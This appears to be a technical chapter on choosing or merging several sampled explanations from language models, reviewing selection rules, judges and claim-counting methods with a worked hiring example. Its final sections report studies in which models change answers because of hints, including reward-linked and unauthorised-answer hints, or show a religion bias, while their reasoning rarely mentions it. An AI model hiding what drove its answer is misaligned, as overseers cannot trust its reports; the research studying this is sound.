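Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a vague text need not lie between the specific ones. But *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) reports a similar problem in 3,000 sets of outputs, about 350,000 texts in all, in which groups of texts share an underlying structure. With commonly used utilities, minimum-Bayes-risk selection returned the text most consistent with the others in its own group in fewer than half of the cases. The selected text could represent the whole set fairly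 well without being the best choice for any one group.

One remedy is to group the explanations first and then choose the most central one in the largest group. If explanations in a group must all be within 20 degrees of one another, the five examples form a pair about support, a pair about certificates and a single vague statement. The two pairs tie, so the rule needs a way to break ties or another sample. Adding a sixth explanation at 5 degrees gives the support group three members, and the rule returns the new explanation because it is the most central of the three. Plain centroid selection on the same six samples would still return the vague statement.

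Grouping requires someone to set a threshold. If explanations could join a group whenever they were within 35 degrees of any member, the vague statement would link the two pairs into one group of five, and the rule would return that statement again. Grouping also drops the other reasons more abruptly. Among the 12 chains in favour of interviewing the applicant, the help-desk group would win with only five chains, and its text would not mention the certificate or the promotions.

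A selection rule can return only what some sample contains. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) notes that minimum-Bayes-risk selection among texts can never do better than the best sample drawn. For outputs with a suitable structure, the study computes the optimal response directly, even if it matches none of the samples. The counterpart for explanations is to count claims across the samples and write a new text.

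### Asking a model for the most consistent sample

An embedding model compares explanations by general similarity, which may not reflect whether they give the same reason. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, leave the comparison to the language model itself. Their title uses "self-consistency" for answer voting, which they extend to texts without an answer that a program can extract and count:

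1. Sample several responses to the same question, usually eight.
2. Put all of them into one prompt.
3. Ask the model which response is most consistent with the rest.
4. Return that response unchanged.

The model can measure consistency differently depending on the task. On a mathematics problem, it can compare the final numbers even when the responses format them differently. One of the open questions asked for a list of names, and no two responses gave the same list. The model chose the response whose names appeared most often in the others.

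The results for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, were as follows:

| Test | One response at temperature 0 | Random sample | Answer voting | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| MATH, % correct | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness score | 62.1 | 62.9 | not possible | 67.7 |
| GovReport, word overlap with an expert's summary | 38.8 | 38.5 | not possible | 40.2 |

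The model's choice nearly matched voting on tasks where voting was possible and improved on a single response on the other tasks. None of these tests involved explanations of the model's own answers. The closest test was summarization, since summaries are also long texts without a single right wording, and the gain there was small.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the responses mattered. They shuffled the responses five times, and average scores barely changed. On GSM8K, the mean was 89.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chosen explanation could still have changed between shuffles, because if six of eight responses reach the right answer, the model can pick a different one each time and still be right. Someone who wants the same explanation on every run would need to know how often the chosen text changed, which average scores don't show.

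Adding samples did not always help. With 16 responses, accuracy on GSM8K fell and the model's choice matched the vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and counted imperfectly. Newer models can probably handle more text than these 2023 models, but long explanations still fill a prompt quickly. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) describes the same difficulty when 30 responses have to fit into a single prompt. Minimum-Bayes-risk selection compares only two responses at a time, although 30 responses make 435 pairs.

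The wording of the instruction affects what the model selects. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the overlap score on GovReport rose from 40.2 to 42.4. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* uses a longer instruction to ignore quality and correctness and to consider content, arguments, examples, style and structure. That instruction could favour an explanation that resembles the others in style but gives an unusual reason, so an instruction to compare only the reasons would suit explanations better.

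It is also unclear how carefully the model compares the responses. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives two examples of the method. The model went through the responses to a mathematics problem step by step before choosing, but on a programming task it chose one immediately without comparing them. The paper suggests that a definite answer makes the comparison easier. Explanations of one fixed answer don't differ in their answers, so the model may well choose among them without comparing them too.

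### Choosing the most probable explanation

The language model already assigns a probability to every text it generates, which provides a score at no extra cost. The probability of an explanation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For an explanation $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the logarithm is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

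Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so the rule tends to favour short explanations. Dividing the sum by $L$ reduces this effect. The probability also depends on the wording. If a model can express one reason in many ways, each version may be less probable than a stock phrase for a reason the model gives less often.

Choosing the explanation with the highest probability can make sampling almost pointless. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to generate five explanations per question, one by always taking the most likely token and four by sampling. A sampled explanation had a higher probability than the first one for only 2.8% of commonsense questions and 3.6% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For the rest, choosing by probability would have returned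 the explanation that the model gives without sampling.

### Filtering by human acceptability

Wiegreffe and colleagues collected these five explanations to test a different approach, in which a second model learns what people find acceptable. They gave GPT-3 the correct answer to each question and eight to 24 worked examples, and asked for an explanation. Three crowdworkers judged each explanation, which passed only if all three found it acceptable.

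Individually, the sampled explanations were worse than the one made from the most likely tokens. On the commonsense questions, 25.1% of them passed, compared with 46.3%. But each set of five offered more chances to find a good one. Wiegreffe and colleagues collected about 19,000 judgements for each task and trained a filter on about 72% of them, keeping the rest for validation and testing. The filter took the question, the answer and an explanation as input, and estimated how likely people were to accept the explanation. The system then returned the explanation with the highest estimate.

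The table gives the share of test questions for which each rule returned an explanation that all three crowdworkers accepted:

| Rule for choosing one of five | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

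The full filter closed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap between choosing the most probable explanation and choosing perfectly. A version without access to the question did nearly as well as choosing by probability, so much of what it learned must concern the text itself. Acceptability in general correlated more with grammar (0.31) than with whether an explanation added new information (0.05). Still, when the full filter's choice differed from the default explanation, people found that the filter's choice more often added information and supported the answer.

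People also compared GPT-3's explanations with crowdworkers' explanations. For one collection of commonsense explanations, they preferred GPT-3's 45.7% of the time before filtering and 70.1% afterwards. For the sentence pairs, the figure rose only from 40.7% to 43.2%. The filter changed fewer explanations there, and the five candidates more often included no acceptable explanation.

Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that selection can make explanations more plausible. Their study cannot show that selection makes them more faithful, because GPT-3 was explaining answers that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, GPT-3 explained answers it had not predicted just as well as those it had. They advised against using such explanations in practice until researchers understand this better, and warned that explanations of wrong answers could mislead people. GPT-3 is several generations old, but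 a filter trained on human approval would have the same limitation with any model.

### Judges and their biases

Many recent systems replace the specially trained filter with a general language model acting as a judge. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) describes a system that solves a problem with four reasoning strategies. One of them samples several solutions independently. When no program can check these solutions, a judge picks the one that is most logically consistent and best meets the problem's constraints. Finally, another model compares the reasoning behind the candidates from all four strategies rather than counting votes.

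The system answered 49.92% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. This score measures only the answers, and it depends on the four strategies as much as on the judging. Kankariya and Arık also found that leaving out some strategies could improve accuracy while using up to 85% fewer tokens. They attribute this to interference when the final model reconciles the candidates, so a larger set of explanations may not be easier to choose from.

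Hariri and colleagues point to earlier research which found that such judges favour some texts because of their place in the prompt (position bias) and favour longer texts (verbosity bias). One can reduce position bias by repeating the comparison with the explanations in different orders and returning the most frequent choice. Verbosity bias is harder to correct for, because a longer explanation may contain more of the relevant reasons or may just pad them out.

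A third problem is that drawing more samples tends to raise the winning score even when the explanations get no better. Suppose that all the explanations are equally good, and a judge's scores differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is too high by an average of about 1.2 points with five explanations, 1.9 with 20, and 2.5 with 100.

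If the judge's errors are systematic, drawing more samples can make the returned explanation worse. A judge that scores longer explanations higher will find longer ones among 100 samples than among five, and eventually length may outweigh quality. Hariri and colleagues call this over-optimisation and cite studies in which results first improve with more samples and then decline.

One remedy they describe is to choose at random, with better odds for higher scores. If $j_i$ is the score of explanation $Y_i$, then

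$$\Pr(\hat{y} = Y_i) \propto \exp(\alpha j_i)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every explanation is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\alpha$ grows, the rule gets closer to always choosing the explanation with the highest score. The formula has the same form as the one for choosing tokens, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/T$. Choosing at random reduces the influence of a single inflated score, but repeating the procedure on the same samples may return a different explanation. Hariri and colleagues also mention combining the judge's score with the minimum-Bayes-risk objective, so that an explanation has to resemble the other samples as well as get a high score from the judge.

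### Choosing chains by entailment and overlap

Selecting explanations for typicality or human approval does not directly target faithfulness. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) tried to select chains that fit the question and answer more closely, then tested whether those chains were faithful. Their method, SEA-CoT, takes a vote on the answer and then scores the chains that led to it. They sampled ten chains per question at a temperature of 1.0 from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023.

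The score adds two parts. For the first, the model reads a chain together with the question and the winning answer, and estimates the probability that they stand in a relation of entailment, meaning that one follows from the other. The second part measures how many key words they share. With $C$ for the set of key words in the chain and $Q$ for the set in the question and answer, it is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C \cap Q|}{|C \cup Q|}$$

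The numerator is the number of key words that appear in both sets, and the denominator is the number that appear in either. If the question and answer contain 12 key words, a chain that uses six of them and no others scores 6/12, or 0.5. If the chain also adds six new key words to explain the mechanism, its score falls to 6/18, or 0.33. This part of the score therefore rewards restating the question and penalises new content.

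Yeo and colleagues ran four tests on the selected chains:

- **Paraphrase:** reword the chain and count how often the model's answer changes. A robust explanation should lead to the same answer.
- **Counterfactual:** change the question so that a different answer becomes correct, and count how often the new explanation shares no words with the change. This gives an unfaithfulness rate.
- **Mistakes:** insert an error into the chain and count how often the answer changes. If the answer really depends on the chain, it should change often.
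- **Utility:** train a small model with the explanations and measure how much they improve its answers, with a correction for explanations that give the answer away.

Across three sets of commonsense questions, SEA-CoT had a better average over the four tests than ordinary chains of thought and three other methods. A separate comparison on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps, isolates the effect of the selection rule:

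| Rule for choosing the chain | Paraphrase (lower is better) | Counterfactual (lower is better) | Mistakes (higher is better) | Utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1 | 6.44 | 62.17 | 11.87 |
| Most probable | 1.8 | 6.6 | 61.8 | 12.59 |
| Overlap only | 1.56 | 5.04 | 70.83 | 14.88 |
| Entailment only | 2.38 | 5.46 | 69.99 | 13.46 |
| Both (SEA-CoT) | 1.2 | 3.81 | 61.24 | 16.97 |

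The most probable chain was no more faithful than a random one on either the counterfactual or the mistakes test. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, people found the most probable explanation far more acceptable than a random one. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the view that probability tracks plausibility better than faithfulness.

SEA-CoT has the lowest unfaithfulness rate in the counterfactual test, but this may be partly due to how the test works. An explanation passes if it repeats any word from the change to the question, and the overlap score favours chains that repeat the question's words. On the mistakes test, which does not depend on shared words, SEA-CoT did slightly worse than random choice. Yeo and colleagues attribute this weaker result to a trade-off with accuracy, because a model that answers less reliably also changes its answers more easily. The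 evidence that the combined score selects more faithful chains is therefore mixed, but the gains in robustness and utility are clearer.

Drawing more samples did not improve faithfulness in the counterfactual test. When Yeo and colleagues went from ten chains to 30 and then 50, the unfaithfulness rate rose from 3.81% to 5.98% and then 6.49%. These higher rates are close to the rate for random choice with ten chains. Utility rose from 16.97 to 18.7 over the same range, and the score on the mistakes test rose from 61.24 to 68.40. They suggest that a larger set makes it harder to find one chain that is good in every respect. Over-optimisation of the score used for selection could also explain the rise in unfaithfulness, but differences this small on a single set of questions might be due to chance.

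## Writing one explanation from many samples

No single sample contains all three reasons for interviewing the job applicant, so a manager who wants them in one explanation needs a new text. Merging means writing that text from claims found across the samples.

### From samples to a merged text

A full merging procedure has seven steps:

1. Split each sample into claims.
2. Group the claims that say the same thing.
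3. Count how many samples make each claim.
4. Drop the claims that fall below an inclusion threshold.
5. Resolve any contradictions among the claims that remain.
6. Write a text from these claims.
7. Check that the text adds no claim absent from the samples.

The simplest way to split a sample is by sentence, which needs no language model. But a sentence often contains several claims. "She ran a help desk for four years, so she could start with little training" contains three claims, about what she did, for how long, and what follows from it. Kept as one unit, the sentence matches only samples that contain all three.

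Grouping requires a test of whether two claims mean the same. One option is to check that each follows from the other. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this into a distance between claims $c$ and $c'$:

$$d(c, c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\,\right]$$

Here $p(c \Rightarrow c')$ is a smaller model's estimate of the probability that $c'$ follows from $c$. Suppose this probability is 0.95 from "she holds a networking certificate" to "she has a qualification", and 0.05 in reverse. The distance is then 0.5, too large to treat the claims as paraphrases. Comparing embeddings takes less compute, but it can place contradictory claims close together, such as "the role is mostly user support" and "the role is not mostly user support", which differ by one word.

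Each sample counts once for a claim, however often it repeats it. If $C_i$ is the set of claims in sample $i$, the share of the $N$ samples that make claim $c$ is

$$f(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(c \in C_i)$$

and the merged text keeps the claim if $f(c)$ is at least the inclusion threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 1/N$ it keeps everything, and with $\tau = 1$ it keeps only what all the samples agree on.

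When two of the remaining claims contradict each other, the procedure can keep the more common one, leave out both, or report the disagreement. It can also check the claims against the input. Checking the input gives the most accurate text, but perhaps not the most faithful one. If the model misread the job advertisement, the misreading may be part of the reason for its answer, and correcting it would hide that.

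The final check is to split the merged text into claims again and look for each one in the samples. This check should also cover connecting words, because joining two claims with "therefore" adds a third claim, that the second follows from the first.

### A worked example with five explanations

Suppose that a model recommends interviewing an applicant, and five post-hoc explanations of this answer read as follows:

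1. She ran a help desk for four years and holds a networking certificate. The role is mostly user support.
2. She ran a help desk for four years. The role is mostly user support, so she could start with little training.
3. Her networking certificate meets the job's technical requirement. She has also run a help desk.
4. She has run a help desk, and her employer promoted her twice. The role is mostly user support.
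5. She has run a help desk and holds a networking certificate. The role is mostly network maintenance.

Splitting, grouping and counting give this table:

| Claim | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| She has run a help desk | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% |
| The role is mostly user support | 1, 2, 4 | 60% |
| She holds a networking certificate | 1, 3, 5 | 60% |
| She ran the help desk for four years | 1, 2 | 40% |
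| She could start with little training | 2 | 20% |
| The certificate meets the technical requirement | 3 | 20% |
| Her employer promoted her twice | 4 | 20% |
| The role is mostly network maintenance | 5 | 20% |

Three thresholds then produce three different explanations:

| A claim must appear in | Merged explanation |
|---|---|
| One sample | She ran a help desk for four years, and her employer promoted her twice. She holds a networking certificate, which meets the job's technical requirement. The role is mostly user support, so she could start with little training. |
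| A majority (three samples) | She has run a help desk and holds a networking certificate. The role is mostly user support. |
| All five samples | She has run a help desk. |

Only the lowest threshold admits both claims about the role. The text includes the claim supported by three samples and omits the one supported by a single sample.

The longest explanation is probably the most convincing, but three of its seven claims come from one sample each, and the reader can't tell which from the text. The majority version is better supported, but it mentions the certificate without explaining its relevance to a user-support role, because only sample 3 connects it to a requirement. Sample 1 contains everything in the majority version, so selection could have returned almost the same explanation. With other samples, three claims could each reach a majority without any one sample containing all three.

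The result also depends on how finely the procedure splits the samples. If "ran a help desk for four years" stays whole, the two samples that say it form one group, and the three that say only that she has run a help desk form another. The strictest threshold then returns nothing, although all five explanations mention the help desk. One solution is to count each sample as support for every claim that follows from it, so that samples 1 and 2 also support the claim that she has run a help desk.

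### Merging by counting claims

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, automated most of these steps for factual questions. They sampled 50 answers per question, treated each sentence as a claim and grouped the sentences by their embeddings. They then discarded groups below a size threshold and had the model write the final answer from the longest sentence in each remaining group. For questions that ask for a list of names, they treated each name as a claim, and the final answer was the list of names that passed the threshold.

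The main comparisons with ChatGPT include two versions that merge at random. One picks random groups and the other random sentences, in the same number as the full method. The table shows results for ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several facts, and QAMPARI, a set of list questions. The F1 score for lists combines the share of returned names that are correct with the share of correct names that are returned.

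| Method | ASQA, reference answers found | QAMPARI, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 37.1% | 15.4 |
| Selecting the answer that agrees most with the others | 39.1% | 18.1 |
| Merging random groups | 42.6% | 9.8 |
| Merging random sentences or names | 41.5% | 15.4 |
| Merging the largest groups | 44.1% | 19.5 |

On ASQA, merging random groups gave most of the improvement over a single answer, so the main benefit came from using many samples. On QAMPARI, where the model invents more, random groups did much worse than a single answer, and the improvement came from counting. Raising the threshold on QAMPARI made the lists more accurate but less complete.

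The merged ASQA answers were about 1.8 times as long as single ones, which gave them more room for facts. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the longest of the 50 samples contained only 37.8% of the reference answers. A perfect merger of the same samples would have contained 56.1%.

These scores measure answers about the world and do not show why the model answered as it did. That includes the scores on ELI5, another of the question sets, which contains questions from Reddit about why something happens. Merging raised the share of reference claims covered on ELI5 from 18.7% to 21.4%.

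Two details of the method would cause problems with explanations of a model's decision. First, the longest sentence in a group may contain claims that the other sentences lack. In the example above, the longest sentence about the help desk also mentions the four years and the certificate, which would enter the merged text because all five samples share the claim about the help desk. Second, Thirukovalluru and colleagues told the model to "add any missing details". In their sample prompt, the question is where a character in a novel lived, and the example answer adds the father's name and the Second World War, which none of the input sentences mention. Extra facts may help a reader with a factual question, but a reason added to an explanation is one that the model never gave.

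*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) lines up five responses word by word instead of splitting them into claims. It uses an algorithm that biologists developed for comparing proteins to find the stretches of text that all five share. A second language model then groups the passages in between by meaning. The merged text keeps every passage whose share of the samples reaches a threshold $\tau$, and the second model repairs the grammar. On biographies, this performed about as well as a method that relies heavily on language models to analyse claims, with a fifth as many calls to the second model.

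Ghosh and colleagues scored facts, refusals to answer unanswerable questions, and answers to mathematics problems. They caution that merging by consensus may not suit chains of reasoning, because the steps must fit together. Word-by-word alignment also favours shared phrasing. In the biographies, 28% of the stretches of text common to all responses contained only function words such as "the" and "of". Explanations that give the same reasons in a different order, as samples 1 and 3 do in the example, would probably align poorly.

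### Letting the model find the consensus

A shorter method is to give all the samples to a language model and ask it to extract what they have in common and write the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, call this fine-grained self-consistency. They usually merged five samples, and they compared the result with Chen and colleagues' method, in which a model picks the most consistent sample.

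With GPT-3.5, merging solved 74.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 70.5% for selection and 69.8% for a random sample. On news summaries, word overlap with a human summary rose only slightly, from 37.7 to 38.6, but GPT-4 as a judge gave the merged summary the highest score in 54.0% of cases and the selected one in 26.5%. When all five sampled programs were incorrect, merging still produced a correct one in 1.1% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 2.2% with GPT-4. Performance improved with up to eight samples and dropped at 16. These tests scored programs, summaries and mathematics answers, but not explanations.

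Without explicit counts, nobody controls how many samples must contain a claim before the merged text includes it. Wang, Li and colleagues print five summaries of an article about the tennis player Andy Murray's wedding, along with a merged version produced by a prompt that asked for the major consensus. The merged version leaves out that the wedding is on Saturday, which appears in three of the five summaries. It includes that Murray is the British number one and a two-time Grand Slam champion, which appears in only one, and its opening sentence repeats that summary almost word for word. This might not bother a news reader, but it would mislead someone who takes a merged explanation to contain the model's most common reasons.

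### Multi-chain reasoning

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, also let a model do the merging, but they scored both the answers and the explanations. Their method has three steps:

1. Break the question into smaller questions, search the web for evidence and answer each one. This produces one chain.
2. Repeat this to get five chains, one from the most likely tokens and four sampled at a temperature of 0.7.
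3. Give the small questions and answers from all five chains to a model, which writes an explanation and then a final answer.

In one example, the question is whether Brad Peyton needed to know about seismology. The merged explanation combines three facts, each from a different chain: Peyton is a film director, *San Andreas* is a film, and seismology is the study of earthquakes. The merging model answers correctly, while a vote over the chains gives the wrong answer, "no".

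Merging beat a vote over the same chains on all seven question sets, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. Some of this gain had little to do with having several chains. On HotpotQA, the merging model scored 56.4 with just one chain and 57.0 with several, while the vote scored 51.3. The extra chains mattered more on FEVEROUS, a fact-checking set, where the merging model scored 65.1 with one chain and 69.4 with five, while the vote scored 67.9.

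Four of the study's authors, who had designed the method, graded 600 merged explanations, 100 from each of six question sets. They rated 82% as highly relevant to answering the question and fewer than 3% as irrelevant. The share rated highly relevant ranged from 60% for estimation problems to 97% for questions about linked Wikipedia facts. They did not grade explanations from single chains in the same way, so the ratings cannot show that merging improved quality.

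The graders then answered the questions using only the merged explanations. When an explanation was highly relevant, their answer matched the model's in about 90% of cases. Yoran and colleagues call this faithfulness, but the test measures only whether the explanation leads a reader to the model's answer. A merely plausible explanation can also do that.

According to an automatic comparison of sentences, the explanation drew on more than one chain for 20% of StrategyQA questions and 25% of the estimation problems. Yoran and colleagues read 50 of these explanations from each set and judged 10% of them better than every individual chain. The rest paraphrased one chain's reasoning. Merging therefore produced an explanation better than any of its sources for only about 2% of questions in the two sets.

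Depending on the question set, the chains stated conflicting facts in 4% to 24% of the method's errors. The merging model had no counts and no rule for such cases, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. In another 8% to 20% of errors, it wrote an incorrect explanation even though the chains contained a correct one.

### Training a model to combine solutions

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model, AggLM, specifically to merge solutions to mathematics problems. They give it a problem and eight proposed solutions, tell it that any, all or none of them may be correct, and instruct it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. A step doesn't have to appear in a minimum number of solutions to be included, so a step from one solution can override the other seven.

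The model was trained with reinforcement learning. It produced many outputs and received a reward of 1 for each one whose final answer matched the known solution, and 0 otherwise. The training data combined cases where the most common answer was wrong with a smaller number where it was right. Training only on cases where it was wrong lowered accuracy, presumably because the model also has to learn when to trust the majority.

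On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a competition for high-school students, a single solution from the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 35.7% of the time. Voting over eight solutions scored 45.9%, merging them with the same model without special training scored 44.9%, and AggLM scored 50.0%. AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when few of the solutions agreed, and the two methods did about equally well when most of them agreed.

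The reward and the evaluation both ignored the written reasoning, and this shows in the two successful solutions that Zhao and colleagues print. In one, all eight proposed solutions were wrong, and AggLM found the right answer, 510, by computing the area of a triangle with corners A, B and C. One vector is labeled as running from A to B, but its numbers are those of the vector from C to B. The area is still correct because the other vector also starts at C. The model's working also includes 508 as a possible answer, along with a statement of uncertainty, but there is no sign of doubt in the finished solution.

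The second solution concerns paying an amount with 1-cent, 10-cent and 25-cent coins. Taking the largest coin first sometimes uses more coins than necessary. AggLM correctly counts how often this method uses the fewest coins possible, but its explanation of the failures is false. According to that explanation, the amount left after the 25-cent coins could be made with fewer 10-cent and 1-cent coins. The saving actually comes from using one fewer 25-cent coin. For 30 cents, the method uses a 25-cent coin and five 1-cent coins, but three 10-cent coins are enough. Rewarding correct answers may improve the explanations too, but these examples show that it does not ensure they are correct.

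### What a merged text can explain

A merged explanation can read better than any of its samples and cover more reasons. But unlike an explanation selected from the samples, it is not one the model produced as its reasoning for the answer.

The difference is greatest for chains of thought. A selected chain $r_i$ at least preceded an answer that depended on it, drawn from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, r_i)$. A merged chain $r^{\star}$ comes later and from another source:

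$$r^{\star} \sim q(r^{\star} \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_N)$$

Here $q$ is whatever does the merging, which may be a different model. None of the original answers came from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, r^{\star})$. One could insert $r^{\star}$ into the prompt and let the model answer again, but then the merged text would be a chain of thought for a new answer. This happens in multi-chain reasoning, where the merging model writes its explanation before its answer. The text about Brad Peyton may help explain why that model answered correctly, but it cannot explain why the vote came out as "no".

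Selected and merged explanations differ less when they are post-hoc, because neither produced the answer. But the model did write the selected explanation when asked for its reasons, while a merged text combines reasons, and sometimes ranks them by importance, in a way the model may never have done.

Supporters of merging can reply that the merged text describes the model's general tendency, whereas any one sample may be unusual. If 90 of 100 explanations cite the help desk and 60 cite the certificate, a summary with these figures accurately describes the model's output, even if no single explanation resembles it. This reply works best when the question is about the model's behaviour over many runs and the merged text includes the counts.

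Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes a related argument about models that make predictions from tables of data, which is that any single explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. Li therefore builds a set of explanations and combines them. In one demonstration, Li generated artificial credit scores from a known formula, trained five models on them, and measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. The correct contribution for the number of credit inquiries was 37.5, and the five models' values ranged from 35.6 to 41.8.

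The average of the five is exactly 37.5, so combining them recovers the formula behind the data. Li defines faithfulness as agreement with the relationships in the data, and by that standard the average is the better explanation. But for someone who wants to know how the model with a value of 41.8 works, the average is less accurate than that model's own figure. Samples from a single language model all concern the same model, but a similar confusion is possible. A claim may recur because it is true of the applicant and obvious to mention, whether or not it affected the decision.

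Some merged texts are easy to test. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) had five agents describe the pattern in a grid puzzle and another agent write a program from all five descriptions. Running the program on the puzzle's solved examples shows whether it reproduces the pattern. The study scored only the program's output, so its results are little evidence of how good the descriptions were. An explanation of a model's decision cannot be run, but it does imply how the model should respond when the input changes.

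The reply about general tendencies needs this kind of evidence. If the shares in the claim table reflect how much each detail influences the model, over many new runs removing the help desk from the résumé should reduce the rate of interview recommendations more than removing the promotions does. A merged explanation should also predict the model's answers to altered résumés better than a single sample does. None of the merging studies above reports such a test.

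The test has to remove reasons together as well as separately. For example, the model might recommend an interview if the applicant has either the help-desk experience or the certificate, in which case removing just one changes nothing. The merged text should then mention both without suggesting that the model needed both.

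## What combining keeps, what it loses and how stable the result is

A merging procedure can carry out every step correctly and still lose the reason that most affected the model's answer. Whether a claim reaches the final text depends on how often it appears in the samples, and an influential reason may rarely appear in them.

### How rare reasons disappear

Suppose that an applicant's promotions really influenced the model's recommendation, but each explanation mentions them with a probability of only 0.25. Each explanation also mentions her short commute with a probability of 0.10, although the commute made no difference. If the $N$ samples are independent and the merged text keeps every claim that appears in at least $m$ of them, then a claim with mention probability $p$ survives with probability

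$$\sum_{k=m}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With 20 samples, the formula gives these results:

| A claim must appear in | Promotions survive | Commute survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 samples | 99.7% | 87.8% |
| 3 of 20 | 90.9% | 32.3% |
| 4 of 20 | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| 5 of 20 | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| 11 of 20 (strict majority) | 0.4% | almost 0% |

If the merged text keeps only claims that appear in a strict majority of the explanations, it mentions the promotions, a real influence, with a probability of about 0.004. Keeping every claim raises that probability to about 0.997, but the text then also mentions the irrelevant commute with a probability of about 0.88. Between these extremes, a higher threshold makes the text less likely to include the commute but more likely to omit the promotions.

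More samples help if the threshold lies between the two mention rates. An 18% threshold requires a mention in at least four of 20 samples, or 18 of 100. Going from 20 samples to 100 raises the chance of keeping the promotions from 77% to 96% and lowers the chance of keeping the commute from 13% to 1%. With a majority threshold, the extra samples only make the promotions more likely to be dropped.

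In practice, nobody knows in advance which claims are real influences, and a threshold can only separate frequent claims from rare ones. If the promotions were the real influence but the model mentioned the commute more often, a larger sample would make the threshold more likely to select the commute over the promotions.

Li defends majority merging by arguing that a claim which recurs across many independent explanations is more likely to be genuine. In Li's system, the explanations start from differently worded prompts, each run hides a random 20% of the input features at every step, and the system revises the explanations until they predict the data well. A claim that survives this process has been tested to some extent. When the samples all come from one prompt to one model, without any testing, a claim may recur because it is a stock phrase.

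A factor can influence a model's decisions even though its explanations rarely mention it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. If each of 20 explanations independently had that chance of citing religion, keeping every reason cited would include it 93% of the time, and a majority rule would include it about six times in a million.

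### Omissions that every sample shares

No threshold can recover an influence that none of the samples mentions. When Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the answer options, one explanation out of 426 mentioned the bias behind the answer. At that rate, a merged text that kept every claim from 20 samples would mention the bias less than 5% of the time.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied a similar design to reasoning models:

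1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. There were six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When Anthropic trained a model by reinforcement learning in a setting that rewarded the use of such hints, the model used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

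Young then tried the six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of those presenting the answer as one the model had given before.

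DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher figures do not show that models have become more open. The definition has a large effect on the score. For the expert's opinion, a procedure that began by matching keywords counted 97.3% of chains as acknowledging the hint, whereas a judge that looked for dependence on the hint counted 53.9%. A merged explanation could likewise pass the first test and fail the second if it listed the professor's opinion as one fact among several, without indicating that it settled the answer.

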